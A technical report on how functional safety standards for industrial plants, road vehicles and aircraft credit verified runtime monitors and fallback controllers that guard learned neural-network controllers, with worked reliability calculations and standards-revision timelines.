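Littlewood and Rushby multiply a component's failure rate by the chance that its monitor is imperfect. IEC 61508 also multiplies two figures, but it does not use a probability of imperfection. It gives credit to a safety function, a complete chain from sensor to actuator that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. A monitor and its fallback controller can form such a chain. The learned controller they guard can then stay outside the safety function, so far fewer of the standard's requirements apply to it.

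### How the standard divides up the risk

The standard starts from the equipment under control, such as a reactor or a robot arm, and treats its control system as something separate. Analysts estimate how often the two together would cause each hazardous event if nothing else intervened, and compare this with the frequency that the operator or regulator will tolerate. Safety functions and other measures, such as relief valves, must make up the difference. The share assigned to a safety function determines its SIL. (ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has its own method of splitting requirements.)

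| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. Routine testing will often find a fault in such a function before it is needed, so the accident rate is the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. The right-hand column is for functions that act more often or continuously. Nearly every dangerous failure of such a function leads to an accident, so the standard gives no credit for a low demand rate.

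### The limit on credit for the controller

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* summarises clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1, which sets four conditions for leaving a control system outside the safety function. The summary is based on an IEC text from 2005, so the clause number refers to the first edition.

- The risk analysis must allow for more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures of the control system per hour.
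- The developer must demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate assumed.
- The developer must identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system must be separate and independent from every safety-related system.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ is the upper limit of SIL 1. Anyone who claims a lower rate for the controller is relying on it as a safety-related system and must develop it as one.

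A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in 11.4 years of continuous running. A hundred machines can demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence in about four months. Further testing does not increase the credit, however good the network is. The earlier calculation for a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour relied on a component rate of 10⁻⁶, which this clause would not allow for a controller outside the safety function.

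The proof of a guard like the train's covers every possible driver, so the developer can list a single failure mode for the neural network, namely that it may issue any command at any time.

### A dosing plant

Suppose a learned controller sets the flow of a pump that doses a chemical into a reactor. An overdose could overheat the reactor and kill someone, and the operator will tolerate this once in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. A monitor measures the flow and closes a shut-off valve if the flow is too high.

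If the operator claims the lowest failure rate allowed, the controller causes 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 = 0.088 dangerous overdoses a year. The monitor and valve may then fail on at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.088 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, which requires SIL 3. The table compares this with other cases.

| Overdoses by the controller | Other protection | Monitor and shut-off valve may fail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 years (claim not allowed) | None | 2.5 × 10⁻³ per demand | SIL 2 |
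| One in 11.4 years | None | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ per demand | SIL 3 |
| One in 11.4 years | Relief valve that works nine times in ten | 5.7 × 10⁻³ per demand | SIL 2 |
| Five a year | None | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | SIL 4 |
| Five a year | Relief valve that works nine times in ten | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | SIL 3 |

Even if the plant's records show only one overdose in 50 years, the operator has to assume one every 11.4 years, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Adding an independent relief valve lowers the requirement again.

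A proof of the monitor's software does not change any of these targets. Suppose the operator fits the relief valve and has to meet a target of 5.7 × 10⁻³. If the flow meter fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the monitor's computer on 2 in 10,000 and the shut-off valve on 4 in 1,000, the total is 5.2 × 10⁻³, which is just within the target. All three figures are for hardware wearing out or breaking. If the valve stuck once in 100 demands, the function would miss its target even with flawless software.

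Software faults are systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes, not wear. IEC 61508 assigns them no failure rate and instead grades the rigour of development as a "systematic capability" from SC 1 to SC 4, which has to match the SIL. A formal proof counts as evidence for that grade. Lundteigen (2026) adds in *Functional Safety*, a university textbook chapter, that each function needs enough hardware fault tolerance, a calculated reliability, and operational failure data to confirm the calculation.

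### Why a robot's controller may earn nothing

A robot arm that moves boxes near people is a harder case. Its learned controller chooses the path, and a monitor with a laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes within stopping distance. If people approach ten times an hour and the scanner has silently failed, someone could be hurt within minutes. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) observes that process plants need their safety functions only when normal control fails, whereas machines need theirs continuously. The paper adds that IEC 62061, the machinery standard, stops at SIL 3 because machine hazards never cause catastrophic events.

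The scanner, monitor and brakes therefore have to meet the full hourly target by themselves. The developer could argue that the monitor rarely has to act because the network also avoids people, but to reach even 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the network would have to misjudge no more than one approach in a million.

Stopping the arm must also be safe for the network to stay outside the safety function. Lundteigen points out that a control function falls within the scope of functional safety when safety depends on it working continuously, as in many machines and railway signalling systems. If the arm held a heavy part above a worker and only the network could keep the part balanced, the network would be part of the safety function, and the monitor could not take over the network's SIL.

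### What the technique tables recommend

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists development techniques and grades them for each SIL. The table gives the 2010 edition's grades for the techniques most relevant here. R means recommended, HR means highly recommended, NR means not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
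|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse monitor on the same computer, with independence | – | R | R | – |
| Diverse monitor on a separate computer | – | R | R | HR |
| Formal methods for specifying software safety requirements | – | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof for verifying software | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

A formally verified monitor running on its own computer therefore fits the tables well, especially at SIL 4. But the tables also list several kinds of testing, and a proof does not remove the need for them.

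The last row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which describes using AI to correct faults in a running system. The title does not mention a learned controller guarded by another function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, goes through the tables row by row, and Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition of it.

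Many engineers read the row more broadly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, treats it as advice against any AI above SIL 1. Klüver and colleagues, one of whom works for the certification company TÜV Nord, report that the standard "is interpreted" as not recommending AI even for diagnostics. Designers respond by splitting the system so that a deterministic monitor without AI takes on the AI component's safety requirements as well as its own. The narrow reading fits the row's title better, but a developer who relies on it needs the assessor's agreement. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it.

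TR 5469 also explains why the formal proof should cover the monitor, commenting that some level of proof is possible for AI, but hardly for a whole application. It allows the monitor to use AI too, provided that developers consider the diversity of the training data as well as of the software. However, using a learned monitor would mean losing the proof, which is the main advantage of the arrangement.

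### What independence requires

If the dosing plant's monitor and controller read the same flow meter, a meter that reads low will cause an overdose and prevent the monitor from detecting it. If that happened once in 500 years, the rate would be 40 times the tolerable one, and proving the monitor correct would not reduce it. Klüver and colleagues similarly note that in circuits where a second channel tests the main one and can shut it down, faults in the main channel's input section can still cause dangerous behaviour.

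Sharing a computer creates further links. Houtermans (2025), in *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, lists what a monitor needs in that case:

- a separate specification, and a different programming approach and set of development tools
- protected memory, so that the controller cannot overwrite the monitor's data
- its own clock, and a watchdog timer that stops the machine if the monitor stalls
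- one-way messages from the controller, with sequence numbers and checksums
- sole control of a permission gate or of the final safety output, so that the controller cannot override a stop

Houtermans illustrates the list with short programs for a dosing pump. The monitor lets a command through if the requested flow is at most 100, is not rising too fast and is consistent with the measured flow. Each check tests for a violation, such as "flow > 100". If a faulty calculation, such as zero divided by zero, produces the special value NaN ("not a number"), every such comparison is false, so the monitor would find no violation and open the gate. The controller itself also reads the gate and sends the command to the pump, so a faulty controller could submit one value for checking and send another.

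The code is only a sketch, and a real project would probably catch both problems. But they show why even a monitor of a few dozen lines benefits from a proof that covers every input, and why that proof must include the path from the monitor's decision to the actuator.

### Where TR 5469 places a guarded network

TR 5469 classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well developers can assure it. The examples in the table apply its usage levels to the dosing plant.

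| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of wear in the valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool drafts the monitor's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller's errors make the monitor act more often |
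| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer plans deliveries |

For technology in class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II, they cover part of what is needed and additional methods can supply the rest. In class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III, although the software libraries that run them may be class I.

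A project may be possible at level D but not at level C. TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, the risk reduction concepts of existing standards are enough for every class, and the network may also keep learning in operation, which is not allowed at the other levels.

A learned controller behind a monitor seems to belong at level C, because TR 5469's example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level D requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The dosing plant's operator could argue for level D by claiming no credit for the controller and designing the monitor to cope with any rate of errors, so that the controller's mistakes no longer affect the safety argument. The monitor would then have to meet the hourly target, which is SIL 4 for this plant, or SIL 3 with the relief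 valve. With credit for the controller, the plant needs SIL 3, or SIL 2 with the valve.

TR 5469 describes switching to a non-AI backup controller and using a supervision function to keep the network's outputs within safe limits. It warns that if these limits are too simple, the network may merely imitate the limiter. For moving machinery, it refers to barrier functions, and it requires the monitor to react while the system can still reach a safe state.

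All of this is guidance, because a technical report contains no requirements that a developer could certify against. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on the report, describes how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question. A developer can avoid most of that question by keeping the network outside the safety function.

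### What the next standards will change

ISO and IEC are writing a successor that sets requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover non-AI safety functions that guard AI systems, and developers will use it alongside existing safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

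Voting on the final text of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still lists the 2010 edition as the published one. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The 2025 draft of Part 1 adopts the technology classes. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. If the final text keeps this wording, a class III network still cannot be assigned a SIL, and placing a guard around it remains the practical option. Developers of class II networks would also need TS 22440, which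 may be published after Part 1.

For the monitor itself, the changes mostly concern evidence. IEC's summary of the new Part 3 lists clearer requirements on formal methods in every phase of software development, with a reference to a 2024 technical specification. It also lists new requirements for offline support tools, so a team that proves and compiles a monitor will probably have to justify its theorem prover and compiler. According to IEC, Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures, which will matter if the monitor shares a sensor or a power supply with the network.

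## What credit does ISO 26262 give to a verified monitor?

ISO 26262 adapts the functional safety standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It can exempt a learned planner, the component that decides how the car moves, from its special development rules if a separate monitor and fallback controller meet the whole safety requirement at full rigour. It gives much less credit to a developer who tries to make a car trustworthy by combining a moderately trustworthy network with a moderately trustworthy monitor.

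### How a hazard gets its ASIL

ISO 26262 grades the rigour it requires in automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. To find the level, analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure matters. Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily prevent the harm, to C3, where they can barely prevent it or can't prevent it at all.

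*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table of all 36 combinations. Adding the three numbers gives the same results as the table.

| Sum | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | The car fails to brake for slower traffic and nobody is supervising (S3, E4, C3) |
| 9 | ASIL C | The same failure with a driver who can normally take over (S3, E4, C2) |
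| 8 | ASIL B | The car fails to avoid a vehicle that partly blocks its lane (S3, E2, C3) |
| 7 | ASIL A | Both rear lights fail |
| 6 or less | QM | A hands-off driving system switches on beside the motorway instead of on it (S2, E2, C2) |

QM (quality management) means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough. The first two rows show why automation raises the requirements. Without a driver to take over, the same failure moves from ASIL C to ASIL D.

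### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition gives one safety requirement to two redundant parts and may lower the level of each. Part 9 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), permits three splits of an ASIL D requirement:

- ASIL C(D) and ASIL A(D)
- ASIL B(D) and ASIL B(D)
- ASIL D(D) and QM(D)

The letter in brackets is the original level. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, each split adds up to 4. Developers may choose higher levels but not lower ones.

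The split is valid only under several conditions:

- Each part must meet the original requirement by itself.
- The parts must be sufficiently independent, or both keep the original ASIL. Two copies of the same device or program generally fail this test, because one design fault would affect both.
- The element that switches between the parts generally keeps the original ASIL.
- If one part is the normal function and the other is its safety mechanism, the safety mechanism should get the higher level.
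- The targets for random hardware failures stay the same.

*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped write the standard, explains the last condition. The method concerns systematic failures, and the paper reports that companies have not always applied it as intended.

To show independence, engineers use a dependent-failure analysis to look for anything that could make both parts fail. For a planner and its monitor, this could be a shared camera or a mistaken requirement given to both teams. Sharing a computer is becoming normal. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) describes cars that run ASIL D braking, ASIL B perception and QM entertainment software on the same hardware.

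### A braking monitor for a learned planner

Suppose a car drives itself on a motorway with nobody supervising, and a neural network proposes how hard to accelerate or brake. The developer writes an ASIL D requirement that the car always keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, and splits the requirement as follows.

| Element | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposes an acceleration, and aims to keep the distance | QM(D) |
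| Monitor with its own radar | Measures the gap and both speeds, and checks them against the minimum distance | ASIL D(D) |
| Fallback controller | Brakes at 4 m/s² or harder | ASIL D(D) |
| Switch and brakes | Carry out the planner's command or the fallback's | ASIL D |

The RSS formula can supply the minimum distance. With the values used earlier, two cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of 58 m if the rear car starts braking within 0.5 s.

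This half second limits how long the system may take to handle a fault. ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose the planner accelerates at 2 m/s² from a gap of 58 m just as the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². Without a monitor, the cars collide about 3.4 s later, but the rear car must be braking within 0.5 s to stop in time. If the radar takes 0.1 s to deliver a reading, the monitor 0.05 s to check it and the brakes 0.3 s to build up pressure, the total is 0.45 s. If cold weather adds 0.15 s to the braking delay, the total rises to 0.6 s and the minimum gap to 62 m, so a proof that assumed 0.5 s no longer applies.

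The same arithmetic applies to perception deadlines. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement for a module that checks whether the car is still inside its operating domain. The module must calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, and the car must request a safe state within 100 ms if the score falls below 0.80. At the slowest permitted rate, up to 0.3 s can pass between the loss of confidence and the request. At 25 m/s, the car travels 7.5 m in that time, before it begins to slow down.

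### When can the monitor meet the requirement alone?

The monitor in the example can do so because its rule covers every possible planner, it measures the gap itself, and the fallback can always brake. The first condition is the easiest to establish. If the monitor relies on the car's ASIL B perception software for the gap, the braking chain is no longer ASIL D, even if the proof and code are perfect. The radar must also detect every vehicle that matters, including stationary ones.

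*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first system for driving without watching the road, gives an example where the problem doesn't arise. A lane-keeping assistant could steer so sharply that no driver could correct it, which is an ASIL D hazard. A simple limit on the steering prevents this without any knowledge of the road. A driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so these are usually rated QM. The developer can then set a target such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which road tests can demonstrate. According to the paper, this separation no longer works when the driver is not an immediate fallback, because a safety mechanism then has to recognise dangerous traffic situations itself.

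If switching off the planner would not make the car safe, for example in a bend, ISO 26262 requires evidence that the independent parts will be available when needed. The fallback then has to be able to steer.

The credit also applies to one requirement at a time. If the same network also steers the car, leaving the lane is a separate hazard with its own ASIL, and a braking monitor does not prevent it. The developer must either add a second monitor for that hazard or develop the network to the required level.

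The planner raises a further difficulty, because the standard requires each part to meet the requirement by itself, and nobody can show that a neural network always keeps a safe distance. A strict assessor could therefore reject the split. The developer could then assign the whole requirement to the monitor and fallback at ASIL D, and show that the planner cannot interfere with them. The engineering would be almost the same, so if the monitor can do the job alone, the dispute is mostly about how the parts are labelled.

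It matters a great deal for the other two splits. When an ASIL B network is paired with an ASIL B monitor, the network must meet the requirement by itself, and the developer cannot rely on the monitor if the network does not.

### BMW's rule-based braking layer

BMW's engineers addressed this obstacle with sensors. Their system, Personal Pilot L3, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified version of its design, a comfort channel drives the car. Three safety channels, which use radar, camera and lidar, each track other vehicles and check whether the car is keeping a safety distance that depends on its speed. The car brakes if the comfort channel reacts too weakly and at least two safety channels request emergency braking.

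In this example, neural networks do the tracking, and simple fixed rules do the checking and voting. The comfort channel has no safety-critical function, so a learned planner could replace it. The product uses a more complicated version, in which the comfort channel also considers safety constraints. If the car violates at least two of the constraints calculated from individual sensors, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

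In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, redundancy does not lower the ASIL of the three sensor channels. Each channel sometimes misses a vehicle, so none meets the safety requirement by itself, and all three keep their original level, ASIL B. They keep it even though a software fault in any one channel could not by itself make the car miss an obstacle. The paper describes this as a limitation of the standard and suggests that a revised version could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact.

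BMW reports that the system is operating within expected norms on the road. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but regulators approved the design, so the system is better evidence of what authorities accept than a simulation would be.

### An ASIL D network with an ASIL B monitor

Yang and Wang propose a different division for FAME, their framework for generating monitors. They would pair a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor, verified to ASIL B for example, and a verified way of reaching a safe state. They say this "aligns perfectly" with ASIL decomposition.

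Pairing a network with a verified monitor does not fit ISO 26262's rules well. If the network meets ASIL D, the requirement is already satisfied and the monitor is an extra precaution. The standard allows this, because developers may exceed the minimum levels, but the monitor does not lower any required level. If the network does not meet ASIL D, the monitor has to compensate. With an ASIL B monitor, the network would still need ASIL B and would have to meet the requirement by itself. With a QM network, the monitor would need ASIL D.

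The proposal also reverses the recommendation to give the safety mechanism the higher level. ISO's reason for that recommendation, given in a note, is that safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect. High rigour is therefore easier to achieve in the monitor. A monitor also has to work when the network fails, so a developer who doubts the network cannot justify building its monitor less carefully than the network itself.

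Raising FAME's monitor to ASIL D would not let it meet a requirement to avoid pedestrians either, because its consistency check misses any pedestrian the network never detects. The monitor could still be a useful diagnostic within a larger safety case.

### Why a correctly built network can still be unsafe

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of Part 9, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the normal performance of electronic systems. A neural network can miss a pedestrian in fog without malfunctioning, because it can run on faultless hardware and calculate exactly what its weights specify.

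A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with functional insufficiencies, such as a camera's poor vision in low sun, and with foreseeable misuse. Its threshold for further analysis is much lower than for an ASIL. Any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) can disagree. In their example, a driver may take their hands off the wheel only on a motorway. The system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers to steer. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. This case is rated QM under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 requires a risk assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that suppliers must give every AI perception component a full SOTIF assessment,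 even one rated QM.

In their example requirements, the module that identifies the road may make no more than one false classification in ten hours, while the target for the car is one undesired event in a million kilometres. At 100 km/h, the car travels 1,000 km in ten hours, so no more than one false classification in a thousand may lead to an undesired event. Other safeguards have to prevent the rest from doing so, and someone has to measure how well those safeguards work.

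ISO 21448 treats a guarded planner's monitor as one measure for reducing risk. But the monitor has insufficiencies of its own, such as a radar that loses range in heavy rain, even though it may be working as designed. False alarms are also a safety concern. When developers split a safety requirement, ISO 26262 requires them to consider each requirement separately, and a monitor that can brake the car by itself carries the full requirement not to brake without reason. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, some kinds of unintended braking are rated ASIL C.

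### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI in road vehicles, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the specification adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle by allocating safety requirements to the AI system. According to the paper, a network that estimates a battery's charge needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the system has no complex sensors. A planner that depends on cameras also needs ISO 21448.

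Developers have to justify their choice of AI technology and the architectural measures around it, such as a monitor or a redundant sensor. During operation, they must watch for emerging risks, have a response ready for unacceptable ones, and re-approve any modified AI system before release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring of AI behaviour and performance as part of the specification's lifecycle.

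Performance targets, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, limit the errors that training cannot remove. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already derived these targets from the acceptable risk for the whole car. ISO 21448 suggests deriving them this way but is vague about how. The current version of ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends the same methods at every integrity level. Yang and Wang's ASIL D network would therefore have no list of methods specific to ASIL D, unlike a conventional monitor.

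*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. One of its concerns is latency, the time a model takes to respond. A separate monitor can reduce this problem for braking because it can trigger the fallback at its own deadline, even if the model has not answered. The monitor does not help with instructions whose harm cannot be expressed as a distance rule.

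### Which tests remain

In the braking example, decomposition removes the need to develop the planner under ISO 26262's rules for ASIL D software. Most other duties remain.

| What developers still have to test | Why the split does not remove it |
|---|---|
| The monitor and fallback, to ASIL D | They carry the full requirement |
| The planner and monitor together | ISO 26262 applies the original ASIL when the parts are integrated |
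| Hardware failure rates | The target for ASIL D, 10⁻⁸ per hour, stays the same |
| Missed and false detections by the sensors | These are performance limits, which ISO 21448 covers |
| The whole car, in known and unknown scenarios | Its remaining risk must meet the acceptance criterion |
| Cars already on the road | The risk estimate made at release may have been wrong |

The last two rows come from ISO 21448. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that developers must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable. A proof cannot show this, because its model leaves those scenarios out.

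BMW's engineers show how large the sensor task can be, even for an ASIL B requirement. In their example, the car meets a partly blocked lane once in 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. If this scenario is allowed to cause at most one death in a billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. Showing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure.

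With two-out-of-three voting, the car misses the obstacle only if at least two sensors miss it. If each sensor misses it with probability p and their errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3p². For each sensor, p must then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 2,450 failure-free encounters by the same method. If the errors of each pair of sensors had a correlation of just 0.01, the number of encounters could rise to about 60,000. Redundancy can therefore save a great deal of testing if the errors are nearly independent, even where ISO 26262 allows no reduction in ASIL.

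### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. Work on a new Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. In mid-2026, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* still listed Part 7 of the third edition as a working draft. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication no earlier than 2027 and named AI among the topics the new edition needs to cover. National standards bodies still have to vote on the drafts, so publication in 2027 looks early.

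Developers starting a project now therefore have to work with the 2018 rules. For a learned planner, the safest plan is to assign the full ASIL to the monitor, its sensors and the fallback from the start, and to budget separately for the sensor tests that ISO 21448 requires.

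## What do aviation regulators accept?

Aviation regulators accept a runtime monitor as one protection among several, but they do not yet let it replace assurance of the learned component itself in the most critical functions. Industry has gone further, with a standard for using a monitor to guard a component, which aviation calls runtime assurance. The main dispute is over how much evidence the guarded component still needs.

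A component's design assurance level (DAL) depends on the worst outcome that its failure could contribute to. DAL A applies to catastrophic outcomes, DAL C to "major" ones, and DAL E to those with no effect on safety. For large aircraft, guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in 10⁹ flight hours and a major one about once in 10⁵. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its concept paper on machine learning that engineers normally treat a recognised development process as enough protection against software errors. They count only the reliability of the hardware and the inputs, and do not give software a failure rate of its own.

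### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

Conventional certification relies on design-time assurance, which means showing before the first flight that each component was developed rigorously enough. The standards body ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, though parts may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

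ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021, marked up to show changes since 2017) uses the term "complex function" for the unassured function that runtime assurance protects. It may be a neural network, a car part with a long service history, or a product whose source code is unavailable. Everything around it must be assured to the level the safety assessment sets. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, by Brat and Pai (2023) of NASA's Ames Research Center, restates several of the detailed requirements.

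| Part | Task | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data from trusted and untrusted sources | Gives the monitor only assured data |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses which function is in control | Meets the level set by the safety assessment |
| Switch | Passes one function's output to the aircraft | Always has exactly one source of output |
| Recovery function (the fallback controller) | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Has its output ready when the monitor selects it |
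| Whole arrangement | Keeps the aircraft within fixed bounds | Handles delays and instability when control changes hands |

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a bound, so designers calculate an earlier trigger threshold. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 m and climbs at up to 5 m/s. If the sensors, monitor and switch take 0.4 s to react, the drone climbs another 2 m. Decelerating at 2.5 m/s² to stop the climb takes a further 5 m, so the threshold can be no higher than 113 m. If the drone still passes 120 m, ASTM counts this as a failure of the runtime assurance system, regardless of what the complex function did.

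In F3269-21, "coverage" means the set of operating conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it, rather than the share of accidents averted. If a monitor detects an engine failure at any height but the parachute needs 50 m to open, the system has no coverage for that failure below 50 m.

This approach is commercially attractive because developers can change the complex function without repeating most of the certification. ASTM lists faster design iterations, during and after initial certification, among the benefits. For a neural network retrained every few months, this could matter more than the saving on the first approval.

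F3269-21 is a voluntary standard, so a developer needs the aviation authority's agreement to use it as evidence. Meeting its requirements also depends on being able to define the safe bounds and measure whether the aircraft is inside them, which is easy for altitude but much harder for a condition like "the runway is clear".

### Why NASA wants the network assured as well

Brat and Pai drew up their recommendations to inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. They agree with most of F3269-21, but they base their own recommendations on four principles:

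- Runtime assurance must itself be highly trusted.
- Its assurance must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent.
- Its assurance must not be lower than that of the function it monitors.
- Using it does not remove any duty to assure the monitored function.

The fourth principle is the main difference from ASTM. Brat and Pai reason that developers must show that the whole system is safe, and that the network and its guard may interact in dangerous ways nobody foresaw. Assuring the network adds a second defence against such interactions. For example, a network that alternates rapidly between safe and unsafe commands could make the switch hand control back and forth until the aircraft becomes unstable, even though each decision by the monitor is correct.

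ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance as "a substitute for poor complex function design". But the warning uses "should", which ASTM defines as a recommendation, rather than the mandatory "shall". Brat and Pai argue that the warning supports their position, because assurance evidence is what shows whether a design is poor.

Brat and Pai also recommend stating safety properties precisely, in formal logic where possible, and showing that the recovery function is safe from any state in which the monitor might call it. Conditions that disable the monitored function must not also disable the monitor. These recommendations address several of the ways assumptions failed in the train example, including weak brakes and a shared sensor. Unlike ASTM, Brat and Pai let the applicant and the regulator choose the techniques.

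### What each position means for testing

Under ASTM's approach, developers focus their tests on the guard and on transfers of control. Under NASA's, they also test the network to the standard required for its role. Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which multiplies the network's dangerous failure rate by the monitor's probability of imperfection, shows how much this extra testing could improve safety. The table assumes a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴, the lowest value Littlewood and Rushby consider credible, and ignores common-cause failures and failures of the fallback.

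| Evidence about the network | Dangerous failures of the network, per hour | Bound for the aircraft, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None, so assume one an hour | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3,000 failure-free hours | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 300,000 failure-free hours | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

The first row might be good enough for a small drone over farmland. An airliner needs the last row, so on this calculation the network needs heavy testing even with an excellent monitor.

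Aviation's usual method gives a different result. If engineers develop the monitor to DAL A and assign its software no failure rate, an untested network adds nothing to the calculated risk as long as the monitor covers every command the network could issue. ASTM's position therefore fits how aviation already treats software. NASA's is safer when the claim of full coverage might be wrong. Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining the network can make a monitor less effective. Developers who want ASTM's quick upgrades therefore need either a monitor whose proof holds for every possible network or a new test of the whole system after each upgrade.

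### The record on fighter jets

The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on American fighter jets, which ASTM also uses as a worked example. The system predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. According to Brat and Pai, it warns the pilot of an imminent impact and takes control if the pilot does not respond. On the F-16, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

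The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s in 2014, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving at least ten aircraft. The system typically intervenes when a pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented, so most of these aircraft would probably have hit the ground without it.

The record is strong evidence that an automatic recovery can work at high speed and close to the ground. It is weaker evidence that one would work with a neural network, because the "complex function" here is a human pilot, which F3269-21 explicitly allows. A badly trained network might fly at the ground on every flight, which pilots rarely do on purpose. The number of aircraft saved also doesn't show how often the system failed to act or pulled up unnecessarily, and a civil regulator would want both rates.

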